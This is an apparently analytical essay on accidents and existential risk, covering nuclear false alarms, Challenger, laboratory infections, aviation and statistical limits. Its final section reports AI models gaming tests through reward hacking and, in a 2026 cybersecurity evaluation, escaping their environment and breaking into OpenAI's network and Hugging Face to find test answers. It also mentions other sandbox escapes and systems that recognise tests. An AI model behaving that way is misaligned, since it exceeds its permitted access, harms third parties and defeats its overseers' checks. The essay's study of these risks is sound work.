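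On 3 June 1980, US missile-warning screens showed first two missiles, then more than 200. Bomber crews started their engines. A 46-cent computer chip had failed in equipment that sent constant test messages to check the communication lines. The messages normally reported zero missiles, but the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers doubted the warning because the numbers jumped about and differed between command posts. The sensors also showed no missiles. The sensor check was a designed safeguard, but it was luck that the numbers were obviously wrong, and a steady, believable number would have taken longer to dismiss. The fault recurred three days later, before engineers had found the chip.

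On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new system and thought that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. Ground radar later confirmed that nothing was coming, but it could not have detected missiles until they were close. The Soviet Union had designed the system so that a person would judge its warnings, but it was lucky that the person was Petrov, who thought that colleagues with purely military training would have passed the warning on. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done with it at a time of high tension, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner.

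Each false alarm of nuclear war fits both theories. Perrow's followers can point out that a trivial fault set it off, and their opponents can reply that people caught the error every time. La Porte complained that Scott Sagan had made a straw man of his group's work. The group had described how some organisations stay reliable, but had never promised that accidents were preventable. His complaint seems fair, and it narrows the disagreement a good deal, since both sides accept that good habits lower the risk but don't remove it.

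The two American alarms are fairly reassuring about independent sensors, but much less so about organisations' ability to learn from errors. After the first, the Air Force fixed the problem with test data, but seven months later a different component produced much the same warning.

### When success erodes the margin

An organisation can also become less safe because nothing has gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people become so used to a departure from the design that they stop seeing it as one. Her example in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) was the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

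Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers intended hot gas never to reach them. On the second flight, in 1981, gas burned part of a ring. Engineers investigated, found that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint, and accepted the damage. It recurred, sometimes worse, and each time the shuttle came home safely. By 1985 engineers were finding damage on most flights. The night before the 25th flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in unusually cold weather. Managers overruled them, a joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

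Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. The rules let them accept a known problem if they had analysed it, and every analysis started from what they had accepted the time before. Stricter punishment for breaking rules would therefore have done little to prevent the disaster.

NASA claimed that the rings had a "safety factor" of three because the gas had burned only a third of the way through them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, thought they had no safety factor at all, because the gas had begun to burn them and nobody understood why. In the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, by contrast, the safety factor measured how far the process was from starting.

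The successful flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight. The programme eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68. At that rate, it had a 70% chance of getting through its first 24 flights without a loss. The second loss, of *Columbia* in 2003, followed the same pattern. Foam had been falling off the fuel tank for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

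A laboratory that guards a dangerous organism for a century faces an extreme form of this problem. When a safeguard works, the staff see no accidents, so they may drop it or keep following the routine after forgetting its purpose. *Organizing for Reliability* describes a gun crew in which one soldier had no apparent job. A veteran of the First World War recognised that the soldier's role dated from when horses pulled the guns and someone had to hold them.

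### What laboratory records show

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found public reports of 309 people who caught infections in laboratories, eight of whom died. They counted 16 pathogen escapes separately, though some later papers, including one by Garbuglia and colleagues, give 309 as the combined total of infections and escapes.

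Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, were blamed for 69.3% of the infections. But 150 of those cases involved one common bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and many came from one outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories across the United States. Without that bacterium, the share falls to about 41%. Procedural errors also caused at least 10 of the 16 escapes. In the largest escape, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019, and more than 10,000 people became infected.

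Public reports miss many infections and exposures. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 infections. Three more years can hardly explain so large an increase, so the total seems to depend on how thoroughly people search. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, listed 71 events, of which an earlier review of medical papers had found only three. They explain that events go unreported because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear embarrassment.

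Secrecy also surrounded the two best-known accidents of the 1970s. Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme, said that the worker who removed the filter at Sverdlovsk in 1979 left a note about it, but nobody copied the note into the logbook for the next shift. Soviet officials kept both the accident and this lesson secret. Manheim and Lewis put the deaths at more than 100, well above the official count. The influenza of 1977 infected millions, and if it did come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, nobody has ever said which one. It may be the most widespread accident in the history of biology, and no investigator has been able to establish which safeguard failed.

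Canada has better data because its law requires licensed laboratories to report every exposure to a dangerous organism or toxin. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reported about 38 incidents per 1,000 licences. The equivalent report for 2024 (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) gave a rate of 67.5 per 1,000.

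This rise looks steep because it starts from 2022, the lowest year on record. The rate peaked at about 94 per 1,000 in 2018, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 rate was not significantly above the average of 55.5 for 2016 to 2023. Tran and colleagues suggest that the rate may have risen because laboratories returned to normal work after the pandemic and because staff had become more familiar with the reporting system after years of training and inspections.

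Infections offer a rough check on whether safety worsened or reporting improved, because people are less likely to overlook an illness than a splash. Between 2016 and 2022, Canadian laboratories reported 25 suspected or confirmed infections, or 3.7 per 1,000 licences per year. In 2024 they reported three, or 2.9 per 1,000. If safety had become much worse, infections should have risen too. The numbers are far too small to be conclusive, but they give some support to the view that reporting improved. However, the rates in hospitals and public health laboratories were significantly higher than in earlier years, so part of the rise may be real.

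The Canadian reports also show that "error" can be a misleading label. In 2018, officials added examples of human factors to the reporting form, and the share of causes that laboratories classified as human factors rose from 13% to 22% in one year. In 2024 the average incident had more than two causes, often including bad instructions, faulty equipment or poor supervision. This fits Perrow's account of accidents as several small failures better than it fits the idea of one careless worker.

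### Aviation and nuclear power

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that people can make a complex, dangerous technology much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that an airline passenger's chance of dying was about one in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977, and one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk has halved roughly once a decade for half a century. Garwin's and Ord's hopeful calculations depend on this kind of steady, proportional fall, and aviation shows that it can last for several decades.

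But air travel grew about tenfold over the same period, so the expected number of deaths per year fell by only about three-quarters. For an existential risk, the total matters rather than the rate. The International Air Transport Association recorded seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. This is an excellent record, but if any fatal crash ended the world, the world would last about seven weeks on average.

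Aviation organisations can also forget what they have learned. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found data showing that aircraft near Reagan National Airport had come uncomfortably close to helicopters more than 15,000 times in just over three years, but nobody had acted on these warnings in time.

Nuclear power has not come as close to its targets. For existing plants, an International Atomic Energy Agency advisory group set a limit of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and suggested that large releases of radiation should be at least ten times rarer. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the limits allow about two cases of core damage and 0.2 large releases.

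There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If core damage happened exactly as often as the target allows, the chance of at least three such accidents would be about one in three, so the record on core damage is not clearly worse than the target. But Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radiation, and the chance of two such releases at the target rate would be only about 2%. The comparison is rough, since some of those reactor-years came before the targets. It is also a poor measure of deaths, which have been far fewer per unit of electricity than those from coal.

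Counting accidents instead of reactors also obscures the fact that three cores melted at Fukushima because the same tsunami flooded the backup generators. The generators could back one another up only as long as no single event could disable them all.

### Learning before the first disaster

Airlines became safer largely because they had many crashes, each small enough for the industry to survive and for investigators to study. Under international rules, investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and investigators normally publish their findings. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because a crash can kill them too.

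The aviation industry also gradually learned from mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it to their company, but the warning never reached other airlines. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them.

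Biologists could copy much of this. Blacksell and colleagues want formal reporting of laboratory infections and escapes worldwide, and Canada has shown that a country can require it without stopping research. Such reporting could reduce operator errors considerably, even with organisms that have never escaped.

However, near misses provide information only about the safeguards they test. Of the 781 people exposed in Canadian laboratories between 2016 and 2022, 96% did not become infected. That figure reflects the effects of gloves, prompt treatment and luck, but it provides almost no evidence about whether health officials could contain a new pandemic virus. In the formula p = c × g × e, near misses can help to estimate c, the chance that prevention fails, but not the chance that the result becomes global or kills everyone.

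For those later stages people have to rely on models. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) simulated the escape of a new influenza strain from a laboratory in the Netherlands. Depending on the assumptions, the escape had a 5 to 15% chance of going unnoticed. Quarantine, contact tracing and school closures contained more than 90% of outbreaks only if each infected person would otherwise infect no more than about 1.5 others. The 1918 influenza probably spread more easily than that. The model also assumes that officials already watch the area around the laboratory closely, which would not be true everywhere.

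The high-reliability studies show that some organisations can be remarkably careful, but one that is less careful could be enough to cause an existential accident. Suppose 99 laboratories each have a one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and one more has a chance of one in 1,000. That laboratory accounts for about 91% of the total risk, so further improvements at the other 99 would do little to reduce the total.

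Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 laboratories in 149 countries at the second-highest level of containment, and 110 laboratories at the highest. Other sources list as few as 43 at the highest level, so governments don't agree on how many there are. Safety rules range from strict to almost non-existent, and the main international standard for managing biological risk is voluntary. Garbuglia and colleagues propose an independent international body to audit these laboratories. Its inspectors would do the most good at the laboratories with the weakest oversight, which are also the least likely to volunteer for an audit.

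## What decades without a catastrophe show about the risk

In 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that if the nuclear arms race continued and more countries joined it, some of the bombs would go off within ten years, through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty (the full speech is in his book *The Physicists*, 1980). No nuclear weapon has gone off since then, apart from tests and other planned explosions, and the political scientist John Mueller counts Snow's forecast among many worst-case predictions about nuclear weapons that never came true.

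Snow was wrong to call the explosions certain, but they may still have been quite likely. At a risk of 5% a year, the world would have had a 60% chance of getting through those ten years without an explosion, and at 10% a year, a 35% chance. His conditions were also only partly met, since by 1970 only five countries had tested a bomb, and treaties had begun to limit both testing and the spread of weapons. Snow was also predicting something far smaller than an existential catastrophe, since one bomb going off by accident could destroy a city but not humanity.

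### What a clean record can rule out

People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the yearly risk of catastrophe, p, has been constant, the chance of no catastrophe in that time is (1 − p)⁸¹, which equals 5% when p is about 3.6%. At any higher p, the chance is below 5%, so the record rules out those risks at 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out much lower risks, which can still be alarming.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 |
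|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.99% |

Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if something has never happened in n trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n. Using this rule to show that the risk met the safety target of one in a million per year would require about three million years without a catastrophe, ten times as long as our species has existed.

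The same rule applies to individual weapons. According to an article archived by South Asia Citizens Wire, the United States has built about 70,000 nuclear weapons since the Second World War, and none has detonated by accident. If the weapons are alike and independent, the chance that a given weapon will detonate by accident in its lifetime is probably below 1 in 23,000. This limit offers little reassurance, because a risk that high would mean about three expected accidental detonations among the 70,000 weapons.

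*What Are the Odds* (2013) argues that classical methods like these are inadequate with so little data. It instead uses Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior opinion and adjusts it to the evidence. Suppose somebody in 1945 thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After 81 years without a catastrophe, they should still give the higher figure a 31% chance. The answer therefore depends mostly on what they believed at the start.

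Both methods also depend on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The limit of 3.6% a year applies to the average risk since 1945, and the risk may have been much higher in some years than in others. For a technology that people have had for only 20 years, the same calculation gives a limit of about 14% a year, and for mirror bacteria there is no record to use.

### How near the near misses were

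Near misses carry more information because there are more of them. The yearly risk is roughly

near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Historians can, in principle, count the near misses. Suppose there have been ten in 81 years, each with a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The average risk would then have been 1.2% a year, and humanity would still have had a 35% chance of surviving all ten.

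Nobody can observe the second factor. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone contributed an average of 0.4 to 0.6% a year to the risk of nuclear war since 1945. If the real chance was 1%, it contributed almost nothing. The crisis could have ended without nuclear war in either case, so its outcome doesn't settle which estimate is right.

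People also disagree about what accidents with the weapons themselves show about the risk. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. A government safety engineer later wrote that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. An optimist can reply that the designers put the switch there for that purpose and it worked. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how often such switches fail in a crash.

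Even the number of accidents is uncertain. The Pentagon's official list has 32 serious accidents, but documents that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained record at least 700 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968. Much of the gap is probably due to differing definitions, since many of the incidents were minor. A longer list also tends to lower the estimated chance that any one incident would cause a nuclear explosion, because none of them did. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser recalls hearing from former missile officers about a 1980 accident in Damascus, Arkansas, where a technician dropped a tool that pierced a missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw its warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

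The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* estimates the risk of nuclear catastrophe only to an order of magnitude. An expected time of 10 years until a catastrophe seems too short and 1,000 years too long, so the estimate is 100 years, or a risk of about 1% a year. The article calls this 2,000 times the risk allowed by a criterion in a 1950s US Army report, which required that accidental explosions kill no more Americans on average than natural disasters do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the criterion was about accidents and the estimate seems to include deliberate war. A risk of 1% a year is quite consistent with 81 years without a catastrophe, as the table shows.

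### What survivors can't see

Only survivors can look at the historical record, so it can't include a catastrophe that killed everyone. This bias is called an observation selection effect. It hardly affects the record on nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them, but it could matter a great deal for anything that leaves no survivors.

Life has lasted nearly four billion years on Earth, but Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers would find a long history behind them even if such histories were extremely rare. The average region of space might be sterilised every 10,000 years, and we might live in a very lucky one. They identified this as a gap in the argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived.

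They looked for evidence that people would have been alive to see whether or not a catastrophe had happened. If a black hole or a strangelet had swallowed Neptune, people on Earth might well have survived, and they could detect the remains by their gravity. All the planets are intact after 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than twice as old. But these facts don't help estimate the risk of a collapse of empty space, which would spread at the speed of light and kill any observers the moment it reached them.

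Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate the risk of a cosmic catastrophe that destroys a whole region of space. If such a catastrophe destroys a region on average once every τ years, the region's chance of lasting until time t is e^(−t/τ). With a τ of one billion years, a region would be about 22 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than 6 billion, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They concluded that the risk is less than one in a billion per year.

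They then assumed, as the Brookhaven physicists had suggested, that natural collisions would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. This puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

Adrian Kent, the physicist who had criticised the Brookhaven report, replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that most of these catastrophes can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, a planet that formed early and one that formed late have the same chance of lasting that long, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the danger. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for the collapse of empty space, which would destroy a region whether or not it had any planets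 yet. That seems to answer his objection for this danger, and their evidence from other planets and stars covers several of the others.

Kent also objected that, under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, natural collisions would be only ten times as dangerous as the accelerator, which would weaken the upper limit on the risk to one in 10 billion. He disagreed that even one in a trillion was "reassuringly small", since the loss would include all future generations. That risk is a thousand times the acceptable maximum he had earlier derived from British rules for nuclear waste.

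Tegmark and Bostrom's limits don't apply to most of the accidents people worry about. They say the limits don't cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or any other danger that depends on new technology.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that selection also distorts the record of catastrophes that people might survive. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among the survivors, the share who find a catastrophe in their past is

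PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Survivors would then have only about a 9% chance of finding the catastrophe in their past, and if they took that record at face value, they would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This error grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that we can't use history to estimate the chance of events that would certainly have killed everyone. The bias is strongest for dangers that people estimate from the Earth's record, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

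Turchin (2022) concludes in *A Pin and a Balloon* that if we have been lucky, a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and a surprisingly small human action could set it off by accident.

But Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, makes a strong case that the bias doesn't exist. He accepts that survivors of a dangerous past will tend to see too few catastrophes. However, survival is also evidence that the past was not so dangerous, and he argues that the two effects cancel out. For example, suppose there are 100 risky worlds, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and 100 safer ones, each with a 10% chance. In both groups, a catastrophe kills everyone nine times out of ten.

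| | Risky worlds | Safer worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 50 | 90 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 5 | 1 |
| Catastrophe without survivors | 45 | 9 |

Someone who finds no catastrophe in their past could be in any of 140 worlds, and 90 of them (64%) are safer ones. They would reach the same answer without considering selection effects, because the chances of no catastrophe in a riskier world and in a safer one are in the ratio 50 to 90.

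The shadow appears only if survivors ignore the worlds where everyone died. A clean record is then nearly useless as evidence, because 91% of survivors in risky worlds have one, as do 99% in safer worlds. But 91 safer worlds survive and only 55 risky ones do, and including this difference brings the probability of being in a safer world back to 64%. Thomas seems right that people should use all their evidence, including the fact that they are alive. If so, the limit of 3.6% also holds for accidents that would have killed everyone.

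The dispute is partly about what we should assume about our place among all observers, which matters far more to other arguments, such as the doomsday argument. According to that argument, we are probably not among the very first humans, so there will probably not be vastly more people after us than before us. Suppose a civilisation that survives its early dangers will have a million times as many people as one that doesn't, and we start by giving ourselves a 50% chance of survival. Gerig and colleagues show that, in the traditional version of the argument, learning how early we are cuts that chance to about one in a million. It falls to 7% if there are many civilisations and the fraction that survive is equally likely to take any value. It stays at 50% if we treat ourselves as a random choice from everyone who might have existed. The three physicists disagree with one another about that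 last assumption.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of the doomsday argument to conclude that the risk of global catastrophe is over 0.2% a year. The argument is a poor basis for such a precise figure because it can give answers as far apart as one in a million and one in two. Its result also doesn't depend on how carefully laboratories are run.

### Natural risk and human-made risk

The record for natural dangers is much longer. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate from this that the annual chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the probable limit drops to 1 in 870,000.

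They also tested whether selection could have misled them. Suppose extinction usually came within 1,000 years, and scientists could appear only after some rare step such as the invention of language. The few species that reached that step would mostly have done so quickly, so their scientists would find a history of about 1,000 years, not 200,000. In this model, selection changes the limits by at most a factor of two. It could have a larger effect only if scientists almost had to take about 200,000 years to appear. They find that implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before people in Europe did. The limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals and of other human species.

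A risk of 1 in 870,000 per year is about 0.01% per century, roughly the safety target. Human-made risks would have to be at least that rare before nature became the main danger. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century is more than 1,400 times higher.

Forecasters are less worried than Ord, and they disagree with one another. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the results of a 2022 tournament of specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have a good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Their median estimates for a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, were 20% and 9%.

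The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. It found the groups about equally accurate, so this most recent check doesn't settle which is right. Skill at forecasting the next three years may in any case have little to do with judging an unprecedented event decades away.

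To compare all these figures, the table turns each into a yearly risk and shows how far it covers accidents.

| Estimate | Risk per year | Accidents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction | below 1 in 870,000 | none |
| Destruction by an accelerator | below 1 in a trillion | accelerators only |
| Doomsday argument | above 1 in 500 | mixed with all other causes |
| Ord, this century | about 1 in 550 | mixed with all other causes |
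| Specialists, to 2100 | about 1 in 1,300 | mixed with all other causes |
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | about 1 in 7,800 | mixed with all other causes |

We can't tell from the clean record which of the last three estimates is right. Humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving the past 81 years at Ord's rate, and a 99% chance at the superforecasters' rate. None of the three gives a separate figure for accidents either. Ord, for example, puts the risk from engineered pandemics this century at one in 30, but this includes both laboratory escapes and deliberate attacks.

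### From a large accident to extinction

Sceptics can point out that no accident so far has come close to ending humanity. The deadliest industrial accident was probably the failure of the Banqiao and other dams in China in 1975, which killed between 26,000 and 240,000 people. Even using the highest estimate, an accident would have to be about 34,000 times as deadly to kill everyone alive today.

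How reassuring this is depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get deadlier. Suppose an accident as deadly as Banqiao happens about once in 81 years. If accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, one that kills everyone should happen about once in 2.8 million years. If they are only about three times as rare, it should happen about once in 15,000 years. But a dam failure can kill only the people downstream, however many dams there are, so we can learn little from this calculation about a technology whose accidents can spread by themselves.

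The sceptics' best argument about such a technology is that an accident becomes an existential catastrophe only if the harm spreads to nearly everyone, the response fails, and the survivors are unable to recover.

A disease can spread through an entire species. People have accidentally carried a fungus that attacks amphibians around the world, largely by trading live animals, and it has probably driven about 90 species to extinction. But many other amphibian species have survived it, and people, unlike amphibians, can impose quarantines. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away, and nobody there died of the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa let one infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. A deadlier disease would probably frighten more governments into imposing quarantines. But quarantine works much less well if people spread the disease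 for months before they feel ill, or if wind or wildlife carries it.

Recovery also seems more likely than not after most disasters. The forum post *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* warns against relying on past luck, but it describes an all-out nuclear war that might kill 70% of humanity as probably not existential. That would leave about 2.5 billion people. If 99.9% died, the remaining eight million would roughly match some estimates of the world's population when farming began. Growing by 1% a year, they could number eight billion again in about 700 years.

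People have survived severe disasters with far simpler tools than today's. The largest volcanic eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

However, few modern survivors would know how to farm without machines, and earlier generations have already used much of the coal and ore that is easy to reach. Nobody knows whether an industrial society could start again without those deposits. If one did, it would eventually rediscover the technology that caused the disaster and would have to keep it safe with fewer people and less money.

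The forecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have disagreed about these later steps as well as about the chance of a disaster. If every extinction begins with a catastrophe, the specialists' medians imply that about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' about 11%. Both figures are high for people who expect humanity to recover from a nuclear war, so the forecasters were presumably thinking of dangers that continue after most people are dead. For example, a mirror bacterium established in the soil could keep infecting survivors and their crops while they tried to rebuild.

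## Whether AI makes accidents easier or harder to avoid

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make existential accidents more or less likely. An AI system might run a laboratory for decades without leaving out a filter, but it might also do something disastrous that nobody trained it to do. AI accidents can be unexpected results, operator errors, or both, as in a serious accident in July 2026.

### How AI accidents happen

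Programmers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour step by step. They do this partly by giving it many tasks and strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score. If cheating earns a high score, training strengthens cheating, a problem researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets over and over without finishing the race. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* adds that such training can push a system towards gaining abilities that would help it succeed at tasks in general.

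Developers make ordinary mistakes too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying code. They meant to train a system to write helpful, uplifting replies, but overnight it began to produce hateful and sexually explicit ones, and nobody stopped it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors applied the theory of industrial accidents to AI developers. Nuclear reactors have accidents even though engineers have a well-tested theory of how they work, whereas nobody fully understands how a large AI system works inside. The researchers therefore accepted Perrow's view that complex systems will have accidents, and advised developers to focus on keeping small ones from growing. They recommended reporting every anomaly, as high-reliability organisations do. They also wanted auditors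 who answer to the board, several layers of defence, and "staged release", in which a company gives more people access to a model only as it fixes the problems that earlier users find. They warned that because anyone can copy an AI system, a company could not recall one that leaked, just as a laboratory could not recall an escaped virus.

By 2026 leading companies were letting outside experts test some models before release. But staged release could not have prevented the July accident, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

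OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to find answers to the test. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that no OpenAI employee directed this, and that none knew about it for several days.

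The models' behaviour was unexpected. OpenAI found that attempts to get round the limits of the test environment had become more common during an earlier training run, which then reinforced them. The test was also so hard that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the AI agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Most of the agents already had the right answer but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test. The break-in didn't improve their scores.

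The operator errors began earlier. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff received an automatic alert and decided that the test could continue. In early July the security team repaired the affected system, but the team's leaders did not know how the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents were back on the internet. At Sverdlovsk, the note about the missing filter similarly failed to reach the people who needed it.

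OpenAI at first treated the accident mainly as a security failure. It later concluded, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had turned to unintended strategies to solve hard tasks. Tighter security and faster detection would help with the first problem, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that they won't be enough if models keep improving. He thinks that developers have to fix the training itself and that nobody knows how.

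People stopped the July accident and the harm stayed limited, so it was nowhere near an existential catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that evidence for one step towards such a catastrophe is not evidence for the remaining steps.

### The first-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers won't be able to learn from their mistakes with the first AI system strong enough to overpower humanity. Developers can study and correct weaker systems, but if this one has the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct it. Safety methods tried only on weaker systems therefore have to work on it the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

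Tests on weaker systems might not show how stronger ones will behave. A weak system may behave well only because it has no way to gain from behaving badly, while a stronger one could copy itself to other computers or mislead the people checking it. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently when it isn't being tested.

Suppose tests put the risk of catastrophe from a new system at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the results don't carry over, and in that case a 10% chance of catastrophe. Under the formula for flawed safety arguments, the total risk is about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure from the tests. Running more tests of the same kind would hardly lower this risk.

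Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had already given a partial reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that people must get the critical attempt right, but argued that they can still learn something useful from earlier failures. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers will see many failures they can survive and correct. They can also use systems they've already studied to help check the next one. OpenAI follows a version of this approach, which it calls iterative deployment.

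How well gradual deployment works depends on how many faults people find. Suppose each generation of AI adds k new faults, and developers then fix a fraction d of all the faults present. The number remaining settles at

k × (1 − d) / d

If each generation adds ten new faults and developers then fix half of all the faults present, the number left eventually settles at ten, but if they fix only a fifth, it settles at 40. Gradual deployment could therefore become less effective as faults become harder to see, even if developers work just as hard.

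Yudkowsky and Soares's critics expect safety methods to keep working from one generation of AI models to the next. Developers could test this by recording, before they train a new model, which existing fixes they expect to work on it. Frequent failures would support Yudkowsky and Soares more strongly than successes would support their critics. Even if the fixes worked on ten new models in a row, the chance of failure on the next could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and the step to a system that can overpower humanity may be unlike the previous ten.

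It would also help to know whether serious accidents follow milder ones of the same kind, and whether people use the time between them. Milder incidents preceded the July accident. Fortune (2026) reports that in April Anthropic, another leading AI company, disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment after being told to try. In May OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got around restrictions to post results on a public website. The warnings came in time, as the gradual view predicts, but they didn't prevent the larger accident.

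### Oversight and pacing in 2026

OpenAI learned a good deal from the July accident, and so did others. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the company paused training of its next model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation by two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and a contractor from another research group (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). This response is closer to how aviation learns from crashes than to how Soviet officials handled Sverdlovsk.

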